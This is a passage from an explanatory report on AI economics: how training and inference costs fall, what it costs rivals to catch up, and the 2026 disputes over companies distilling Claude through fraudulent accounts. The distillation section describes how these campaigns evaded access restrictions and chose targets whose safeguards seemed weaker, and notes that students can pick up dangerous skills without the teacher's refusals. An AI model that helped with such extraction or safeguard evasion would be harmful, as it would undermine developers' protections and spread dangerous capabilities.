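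Amodei runs a company that sells such models and needs investors to pay for them, but the spending data support his claim. Training costs have kept rising through years of rapid progress in methods. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that company-wide spending on computing is also rising, by a factor of about 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the wider pattern a Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use, because they made steam power worth using for more things. The same can happen with computing if a fall in its price increases use by a larger proportion.

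At the frontier, more compute has mattered much more than better methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* compares the best model in its data from 2022–23, a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama, with the best from 2024–25, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The growth in compute was enough to explain the whole improvement in score, and GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. But the data stop in March 2025, so they exclude most of the models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

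Rising budgets show that developers and investors expect better models to pay off, but they could be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut spending sharply if revenue is lower than expected, which would slow the fivefold growth in compute.

Growth could also slow because the leading companies run out of chips to buy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, they can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Quadrupling that supply every year would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from around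 $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

### Cheaper access and better performance

Improvements in chips and methods make existing capabilities cheaper and new ones possible. As the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, more developers can afford to reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

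If one holds investment fixed instead, performance rises. This is the performance effect, and it helps rich developers as well as poor ones. By the time a small company can afford last year's best model, the largest developers can usually train a better one.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three groups: large investors, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small research groups. Suppose a capability costs $500 million today and the cost falls by a factor of 4.5 each year. A company with $10 million could train a model with that capability after about 2.6 years, and a research group with $100,000 after about 5.7 years.

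This illustration assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods. In practice, the largest developers widen their lead by increasing their budgets fastest, keeping some methods secret and, in a few cases, designing their own chips. On the other hand, the illustration assumes that developers can use only the models they train themselves, although some leading companies publish their models' weights or sell access to them.

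### What it costs to follow

The access effect gives a simple estimate of what a follower pays to reach a capability that someone else already has:

**cost after *t* years = original cost ÷ (hardware gain × methods gain)<sup>*t*</sup>**

If computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year and better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 3, the cost of training a model to a given capability falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year, or 89 over three years. A capability that cost $500 million to train would then cost about $5.6 million. The table shows the same calculation with other rates from the previous section, and with hardware that gets no cheaper.

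| Yearly gain from methods | Cost after three years, hardware improving 1.49× a year | Cost after three years, flat hardware prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | $37 million | $122 million |
| 3× | $5.6 million | $19 million |
| 6× | $0.7 million | $2.3 million |
| 10× | $0.15 million | $0.5 million |

If hardware prices stay flat, the cost is 3.3 times higher, a smaller effect than slowing progress in methods from 3× to 1.6×. Chip rents can also rise, as they did in 2026. A follower paying 30% more for chips that are no better would need $24 million instead of $19 million.

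There are good arguments for both slower and faster rates than the 3× in the main example. A follower can use better data as well as better methods, which supports a faster rate, like the 6× from Ho and colleagues. But a follower aiming at a fixed capability needs less compute each year, so its runs get smaller and it may miss some of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to depend on scale. The 3× rate is a reasonable middle value, but the true cost could easily be several times higher or lower than $5.6 million.

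These figures cover only the computing for the final training run. Twenty staff would cost $6.6 million a year at $330,000 each, the figure Cottier and colleagues used. That is more than the training run in the main example. At the fastest rate in the table, the run would cost less than one employee. After a few years, a follower's budget therefore depends more on staff, data and experiments than on how fast chips and methods improve.

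Roodman (2026) calculates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of using a model at a given level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. That rate applies to running models, so it doesn't belong in the formula for training them.

If the leading developer's training costs keep multiplying by 3.5 each year, a developer that spent $500 million on a run will spend about $21 billion on one three years later. A rival that kept spending $500 million a year would still improve its models, but it would be about 16 months behind after three years and 32 months behind after six, assuming both had the same methods and chips.

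### When a delay matters

A delay matters little if the user only needs performance at a fixed standard. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who wants to beat human players gains nothing from a stronger program. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Once the leaders get close to the highest possible accuracy on a task like this, further spending hardly helps them and others catch up.

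Fogelson and colleagues test this mathematically by comparing a leader whose compute grows quickly with a follower whose compute grows more slowly, but still exponentially. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, the performance gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing. If it has no limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute *C*, more slowly than log(log *C*).

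The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. In this example, the leader makes a tenth as many mistakes per step as the follower, and both then become ten times as reliable:

| | Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 10-step task, before | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 points |
| Success on a 10-step task, after | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Longest task with an even chance of success, before | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
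| Longest task with an even chance of success, after | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

Customers who check a model's work every ten steps would soon see no reason to pay for the leading model, but its advantage would be larger than ever for those who want to hand over a whole project.

Even where the gap closes, it may grow for years first. In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the difference in loss between a leader and a developer with a constant budget peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. This result also depends on some improvements in methods reaching every developer. If leaders kept most of their discoveries secret, the gap would take longer to close.

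In direct competition, even a small lead can be worth a lot. A slightly faster trading program can take most of the profit, and a lawyer needs only a better argument than the other side's to win. Pilz and colleagues add that an early leader may keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for example by building its model into software they already use.

Delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities mainly gives governments and leading developers time to prepare defences. If a model can guide a novice through the main steps of making a biological weapon, a better model may add little to the danger, and cheaper training will eventually let many developers build a model good enough to do the same. The extra time is more useful for software, where defenders can use an advanced model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them with weaker models, than for biology, where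 a cure may be much harder to find than a toxin.

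## What does it cost to copy a finished model and run the copies?

Copying a finished model takes minutes and costs almost nothing. Each running copy uses expensive chips for as long as it runs, but the cost of running models is falling quickly. In 2024 and 2025, the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Spending on a single task can still rise, because the newest models do longer and harder work.

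### Copying the file and loading it

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy it in about 13 minutes. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights but needs only half a byte for each, so copying it over the same link would take less than seven minutes.

To run the model, the operator has to load its weights into the fast memory attached to AI chips. The 72 chips in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks have 13.4 terabytes of this memory, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). That is about 186 gigabytes per chip, so a one-terabyte model needs at least six chips. If an owned chip costs about $2 an hour, as in the rough calculation earlier, keeping the model loaded costs $12 an hour, or about $105,000 a year, even if nobody uses it. At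 the $10 an hour that SpaceX was asking for Blackwell chips in November 2026, the same six chips would cost about $525,000 a year.

### How much use the training compute would buy

Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, and running the model takes about 2. The compute that trained a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens could therefore process three times as many tokens:

**tokens = (6 × *N* × *D*) ÷ (2 × *N*) = 3 × *D***

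DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same compute could generate about 44 trillion. Dividing by the length of the training run gives the number of copies that the training cluster could run at once:

**copies = 3 × *D* ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second for each copy)**

DeepSeek pre-trained its model on 2,048 chips in about 54 days. If each copy writes 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI takes as roughly the slowest speed users accept, the same chips could run about 270,000 copies, or 130 per chip. A developer that has just trained a model therefore already owns the hardware to run many copies of it, and could also use those copies for its own research.

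The number of output tokens is usually much lower, because the formula also counts input tokens. If a request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a ninth of the tokens are output, so processing 3*D* tokens yields only *D*/3 output tokens.

Chips also achieve lower utilisation when they generate text. In training, they process many tokens of a passage at the same time. In generation, each token depends on the one before, so the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again at every step and sit idle much of the time. If utilisation is 35% in training and 10% in generation, the number of copies falls from 270,000 to about 77,000.

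Long texts require computation that the 2-FLOP rule leaves out. A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and doubling the length roughly quadruples it.

Reinforcement learning adds to the training compute, so the same amount of compute could generate more than 3*D* tokens, where *D* is the number of pre-training tokens. If reinforcement learning takes a fifth of the total training compute, the figure is 3.75*D* tokens. But it also trains models to reason at length, so each task uses more tokens.

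The factor of 3 still holds for mixture-of-experts models, because the number of weights used per token cancels out. The problem is memory, because all the weights have to be loaded even though only some are used for each token. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion per token, so it needs about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 32 billion weights but about 30 times as much memory.

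### Sharing one copy among many users

Operators make better use of the chips by batching, which means serving many users from the same loaded weights. A GB200 rack takes about 0.87 milliseconds to read all of Kimi K2.6's weights from memory. With 300 users, each read produces 300 tokens, one per user. The rack holds only one copy of the model, but each user seems to have a separate one.

Epoch AI calculates how long a rack needs for a batch of *B* requests, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output:

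**time in milliseconds = 869 + 0.5 × *B* or 1.5 × *B*, whichever is larger**

The first expression is the time spent moving data. Reading the weights a thousand times takes about 869 milliseconds however many users there are, and each user's own text adds half a millisecond. The second is the time spent on arithmetic. The operator can do both at once by processing one batch's input while generating another's output, so the total time is the longer of the two.

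The next table applies this formula, with the rack's 72 chips costing $2 an hour each.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the rack | Chip cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 | $0.37 |
| 300 | 980 | 294,000 | $0.14 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 | $0.06 |
| 2,000 | 330 | 667,000 | $0.06 |

Serving more users in one batch makes each token cheaper, up to about 870 users. Beyond that, the chips' arithmetic speed is the limit, so adding users slows everyone down without making tokens any cheaper. A company with few customers can't fill its batches, so it pays more per token for the same model on the same chips.

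Real racks are slower than this. When Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 tests on real hardware, they fit best with chips reaching 65% of their top arithmetic speed and 30% of their top memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds at each step. Operators recover some of the lost speed with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them together. With these adjustments, the estimate for a GB200 rack is 400,000 tokens a second.

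Each conversation also needs its own memory. The system stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token. After loading the weights, a GB200 rack has room for about 46,000 conversations of 8,000 tokens, but only 2,900 of 128,000 tokens.

AI agents make this worse because their conversations are so long. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion (Downing 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*). Agents mostly reread earlier text, and keeping that text in the cache saves computation but fills the memory. SemiAnalysis describes how operators move part of the cache to slower, cheaper memory and send each conversation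 back to the machine that already holds its text.

### How many copies the world's chips could run

At the end of 2025, the world had about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, roughly 40% of its AI computing. Epoch AI estimates how much output they could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. The last two columns follow from that estimate, at $2 per chip-hour and 35 tokens a second for each copy:

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Chip cost per million output tokens | Copies running at once |
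|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | $0.09 | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | $0.31 | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | $3.80 | 14 million |

Sixteen times as much input cuts the number of copies by a factor of 40. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for agents, because the calculation treats every request as new, while a real agent can reuse most of its cache.

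Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, look further ahead, to the chips that manufacturers could ship from 2025 through 2027. Their method has two steps:

1. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory on AI chips, is what limits chip production. From forecasts of memory shipments, they calculate how many chips manufacturers could make, counted as equivalents of Nvidia's GB300.
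2. They multiply this by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at once. An agent here means one session of a model, working continuously.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that these chips could run about 30 to 170 million frontier agents. The estimate for Claude Fable 5 alone is 30 to 60 million, while the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 full-time employees. The frontier agents would therefore supply the working hours of about 140 to 720 million people, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

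This is an upper limit, because it is based on every chip running agents, whereas Anthropic, for example, uses most of its computing for research. If a fifth of the chips ran agents, the range would be 6 to 34 million. Delays in building data centres could also keep some chips out of use past 2027.

Capacity to run agents is growing faster than the raw computing power of chips. Using chip sales and a new index, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured with 8-bit numbers rose 2.6-fold. The index counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The average unit of computing power could therefore support almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. Part of the reason may be that newer systems link 72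 chips closely enough to share one large model.

### How fast the price of a result falls

The price per token is a poor guide to what users pay, because one model may need ten times as many tokens as another to answer the same question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost of completing a whole benchmark. They multiply the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price anyone charged per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks are GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software).

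They then fit this equation:

**ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + *c* × *t***

Here *t* is time in years. The score term allows for better models costing more, so *c* measures how the price changes for models that perform equally well. The price falls by a factor of e<sup>−*c*</sup> each year. The main results use only models that offered good value when they appeared, which excludes any that were both worse and more expensive than an earlier model.

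A price can fall because sellers accept smaller profits, because chips improve or because methods improve. To remove the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues repeat the calculation with open-weight models alone. Anyone with chips can sell access to these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They then divide by 1.43 to remove the effect of hardware, since an older estimate found that a fixed amount of computing gets 30% cheaper each year (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). They attribute what remains to methods, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. The table shows the yearly factors, with 90% intervals in brackets:

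| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) |
| Share due to competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Share due to hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Share due to methods | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |

The two estimates for methods agree well, but each is what remains after the other factors are taken out, so it includes any error in those steps. If companies that run open-weight models also cut their profits in this period, methods contributed less than 3×. The choice of models matters even more. When the calculation includes open-weight models that were poor value, the open-weight price on GPQA Diamond falls by only 1.2× a year, less than we should expect from hardware alone. The 3× therefore applies to users who always switch to the best-value model. On SWE-bench Verified,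 the price fell by 4.7× a year, but with only 13 data points the interval runs from 0.7× to 32×, so the price may even have risen slightly.

The price of achieving a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year among the highest-scoring models and 1.7 a year among the lowest-scoring. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, but it used the price per token, which doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models need.

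Prices fall faster in more recent data than in *The Price of Progress*. Roodman found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess fell 13-fold a year, or about 47% a quarter. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, a fall of roughly 725-fold according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). That is about 90-fold a year, which is unusually fast even for this trend.

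The price of reaching a given benchmark score probably falls faster than the cost of real work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that small models distilled from larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be less reliable elsewhere. Models below a certain size may also be unable to do general work as agents, however well they are trained.

### Why a task can cost more while tokens get cheaper

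The cost of a task depends on two numbers, which can move in opposite directions:

**cost per task = price per token × tokens per task**

If the price per token falls to a tenth but a slightly better result takes 100 times as many tokens, the task costs 10 times as much. Something similar has happened with the best models. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose by 3× to 18× a year, although the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, to get the best result it could from o3.

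Among good-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast at a constant cost per test, and higher spending accompanied the rest of the progress. Holding cost constant made much less difference for mathematics and software, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making each test much more expensive.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning adds a lasting cost to running models. In his view, it helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so users pay for the improvement every time they run the model. A developer can spread training costs over more users, but can't do the same with these per-use costs. Epoch AI accepts much of this for new and difficult tasks but expects the extra cost to be temporary. If an AI first manages a task at a cost of $50,000 and the cost falls tenfold each year, the same task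 costs $500 two years later.

Later models may also need fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to solve the same share. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost was still only about a third as high.

Both sides can be right, because Ord describes the cost of the newest tasks and Epoch AI describes the cost of a fixed task. A company that always wants the best performance may see its bill rise every year, while one that repeats the same job should see it fall. People also find more uses for AI as it improves. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every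 month. A 13-fold yearly fall in prices halves them only about every three months, too slowly to offset that growth.

### Comparison with a second human expert

A developer pays to train a model once, and each extra copy adds only running costs. Training a second surgeon or engineer takes about as many years as training the first, because nobody can copy what one person knows into another's head. If educating one expert costs $300,000, educating a thousand costs $300 million.

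Those running costs can be far below a salary. A copy of Kimi K2.6 writing 35 tokens a second produces 126,000 tokens an hour. At $3.80 per million tokens, the cost for long inputs, that comes to about 50 cents an hour if chips cost $2 an hour, or $2.40 if they cost $10. An AI researcher who costs $330,000 a year and works 2,000 hours a year comes to $165 an hour.

But an hour of the model's time may be worth much less than an hour of the researcher's. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a person has to check and correct everything a copy writes, that person's time can easily cost more than the chips.

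Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. A second human expert has had different teachers and cases, and may notice a mistake the first missed. A thousand copies given the same problem are more likely than human experts to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Copies are most useful when there is a lot of separate work to divide among them.

People get better at a job by doing it, while a model's weights normally stay the same after release. A copy can keep notes, but rereading them takes up memory and chip time. When the developer trains the model further, it can update every copy within minutes, whereas a hospital has to teach a better technique to each surgeon separately.

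## Can a rival reach the same capability for less?

A rival can usually reach a capability for much less than the first developer spent. It can skip most of the failed experiments, build on a model whose weights are public, or train its own model on the outputs of the first developer's model. It still has to pay for chips, staff and data, and by the time it catches up, the first developer has often released something better. In 2026, the best open-weight models were about two to six months behind the best commercial ones on general tests, and probably further behind on tests whose questions are secret.

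Better chips and methods make a capability cheaper for anyone who waits. The savings below are different, because they depend on someone else having built the model first:

| Route | What it saves | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | Much of the search for good methods | Details that papers leave out, and its own training run |
| Hired staff | Repeating experiments that failed elsewhere | Salaries, data and computing |
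| Knowing that something works | The risk of a search that finds nothing | The search itself |
| Open-weight models | Pre-training | Further training, and chips to run the model |
| Distillation | Much of the work of post-training | A capable model to train, and access to a better one |
| Stolen weights | Nearly all the development cost of one model | Chips to run it, and everything needed to build the next |

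### Learning what already works

A rival that knows what worked for the leader can spend much less, because final training runs account for only a small part of the cost of research computing. Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on research computing, including $100 million on the final run. A rival that repeats the final run and a fifth of the other work pays $280 million, even if it uses the same chips and methods.

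Denain and Wu point out that a rival can benefit from learning that something is possible. Suppose a laboratory has ten possible approaches to building a new capability. Each costs $20 million to try, and there is an even chance that none works. If one does, the laboratory finds it after 5.5 attempts on average, for $110 million. If none does, it loses $200 million. The average search therefore costs $155 million, or $310 million per success. A rival that knows one of the ten works can expect to pay $110 million, and a rival that knows which one pays $20 million.

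Developers publish some of this knowledge. In 2026, for example, Moonshot reported that changing how a model's layers pass on information cut training compute by a fifth in its experiments. Any competitor can now try the change, though a method that works on one company's chips and data may need a lot of adjustment elsewhere.

People who leave a leading laboratory also know things that papers seldom report, such as which promising ideas failed at full scale. The law generally forbids them to take code or documents, and their knowledge goes out of date as their former employer's work advances.

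Someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product without paying to develop it. But the weights don't include the training data, the code or the results of the developer's experiments, so the thief would find it hard to build a successor.

Open-weight models offer a similar starting point, and using them is legal. A company can download one and pay only to train it further for its own purpose. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. A company can therefore adapt such a model but can't repeat its pre-training, so it usually has to wait for someone else to release a better one.

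### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is a normal and legitimate technique. As Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes, leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The usual steps are:

1. The developer pre-trains a student or downloads an open-weight model. The student must already be reasonably good with language.
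2. The developer writes or collects prompts for the skills it wants, such as programming problems.
3. The teacher answers the prompts, and the developer saves the answers, with the teacher's written reasoning if possible.
4. Software or another model removes wrong and repetitive answers.
5. Training adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to write what the teacher wrote.
6. The developer tests the student and collects more examples of whatever it does badly.

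Step 5 minimises the same kind of loss as ordinary pre-training:

**loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>) ÷ *n***

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the teacher's answer. Each *p* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. If the student assigns every token a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39. If training raises each probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69.

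A developer that owns the teacher can also train on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which makes each example more informative. A rival that buys access usually sees only the finished text.

Distillation is cheap because the student model learns from a teacher model that can already solve the problems. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning has to generate about a hundred attempts to get one correct solution to reward. A teacher that solves the problem half the time needs only about two. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, which saves the cost of human graders.

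### The disputes of 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

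None of the three companies had responded when the news site TechInformed covered the accusation. OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

Anthropic then accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, in a letter described by Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five. The periods differ, so the last column converts them to a daily rate:

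| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Exchanges per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought saved conversations from data sellers, and that MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models, probably to collect customers' exchanges.

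Not all of these exchanges became training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, though they also saved some of the answers for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made broader claims in a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

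The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those features are good evidence that the companies valued the data, but they don't show how much worse the companies' models would have been without it. Anthropic's evidence about individual accounts is more specific, but Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. Those limits don't cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026).

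The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. But most of the teacher models it lists for DeepSeek, including GPT-5, came out after the first version of DeepSeek-V3, so DeepSeek could only have used them for later versions.

### What distilled data costs

MiniMax's campaign allows a rough comparison with the cost of original research. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, going by the programmer Willison, who gives the prices of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as half of that. The length of a typical exchange is a guess, so the table uses a short one and a long one:

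| Assumed exchange | Price of one | 13 million (MiniMax) | 151 million (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 2.4 cents | $0.3 million | $3.6 million |
| 20,000 tokens in, 3,000 out | 14 cents | $1.8 million | $21 million |

Even $1.8 million is only about 1% of what MiniMax spent on research computing in the first nine months of 2025. Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on research computing that year, so the data was very cheap compared with the work that made it possible. A complete copy would cost more than the data, because MiniMax also had to train its own model. Anthropic's spending also covered several models and a lot of other research.

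The real price may have been even lower. The American agencies say Chinese companies saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and Anthropic says the account networks often used stolen credit cards.

Estimates of training compute give a better idea of the saving on a whole model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Its estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months before, is about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, although it labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. At the price and utilisation used earlier for the $800 million run, training would cost about $9 million for Kimi K2.5 and $106 million for GPT-5.

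Distillation can explain only part of that elevenfold difference. Methods had improved in the meantime, and OpenAI may not have used its compute efficiently. Moonshot's total also leaves out the compute that went into any teacher model it used.

Developers can make distillation more expensive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new defences cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If a distiller pays for every attempt, a 90% cut would raise the cost of MiniMax's long exchanges from $1.8 million to $18 million, and a 99% cut to $180 million, which is more than MiniMax spent on research computing in those nine months.

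A distiller can avoid some of this cost by choosing an easier target. Z.ai gave up trying to distil Claude Fable's hacking skills and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. The defences also cost Anthropic money. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At Opus 5.5's prices, each trillion tokens would bring in $4 million to $20 million.

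### What the student fails to acquire

Early attempts to imitate a model by training another on its outputs reproduced its style better than its knowledge. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model and called the result Alpaca. The examples cost less than $500 and the extra training less than $100. Alpaca followed instructions well, but researchers at Berkeley soon found that models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's style without becoming much more accurate on subjects that the examples didn't cover.

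Modern student models start out more capable, and they learn from the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. In an Anthropic experiment that 许 describes, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. A student trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, failing 44% more tasks. This is why Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning.

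Anthropic also finds that distilled reasoning can help a student model with subjects that the examples hardly mention, including dangerous ones in biology and hacking. The teacher model's safeguards don't transfer in the same way. Some are separate filters and account checks, which aren't part of the teacher's answers. The student learns to refuse a dangerous request only if its developer includes refusals in the training data.

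A rival that trains a model on the leader's outputs also can't learn from them how to build the next model. The outputs don't contain the leader's training tasks, its code or the results of its failed experiments. To overtake the leader, the rival has to do much of that research itself.

### How far behind the followers are

If catching up is cheap, rivals should match new models quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, tests this with an index of model performance from Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight release, he takes the day the weights became public and looks back to the first day that a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high:

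| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag at release therefore understates how far behind followers are on an average day. But Moonshot sold access to the model before publishing the weights, so the company itself was less than 64 days behind.

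Other broad measures give similar results. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts. The best closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

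Results for single models vary more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different Artificial Analysis index and finds lags from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Public benchmarks probably understate the gap, since developers can train for them and distilled models do especially well on them. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. This is consistent with public benchmarks understating the gap, though some of the difference could arise because the private benchmarks test other skills.

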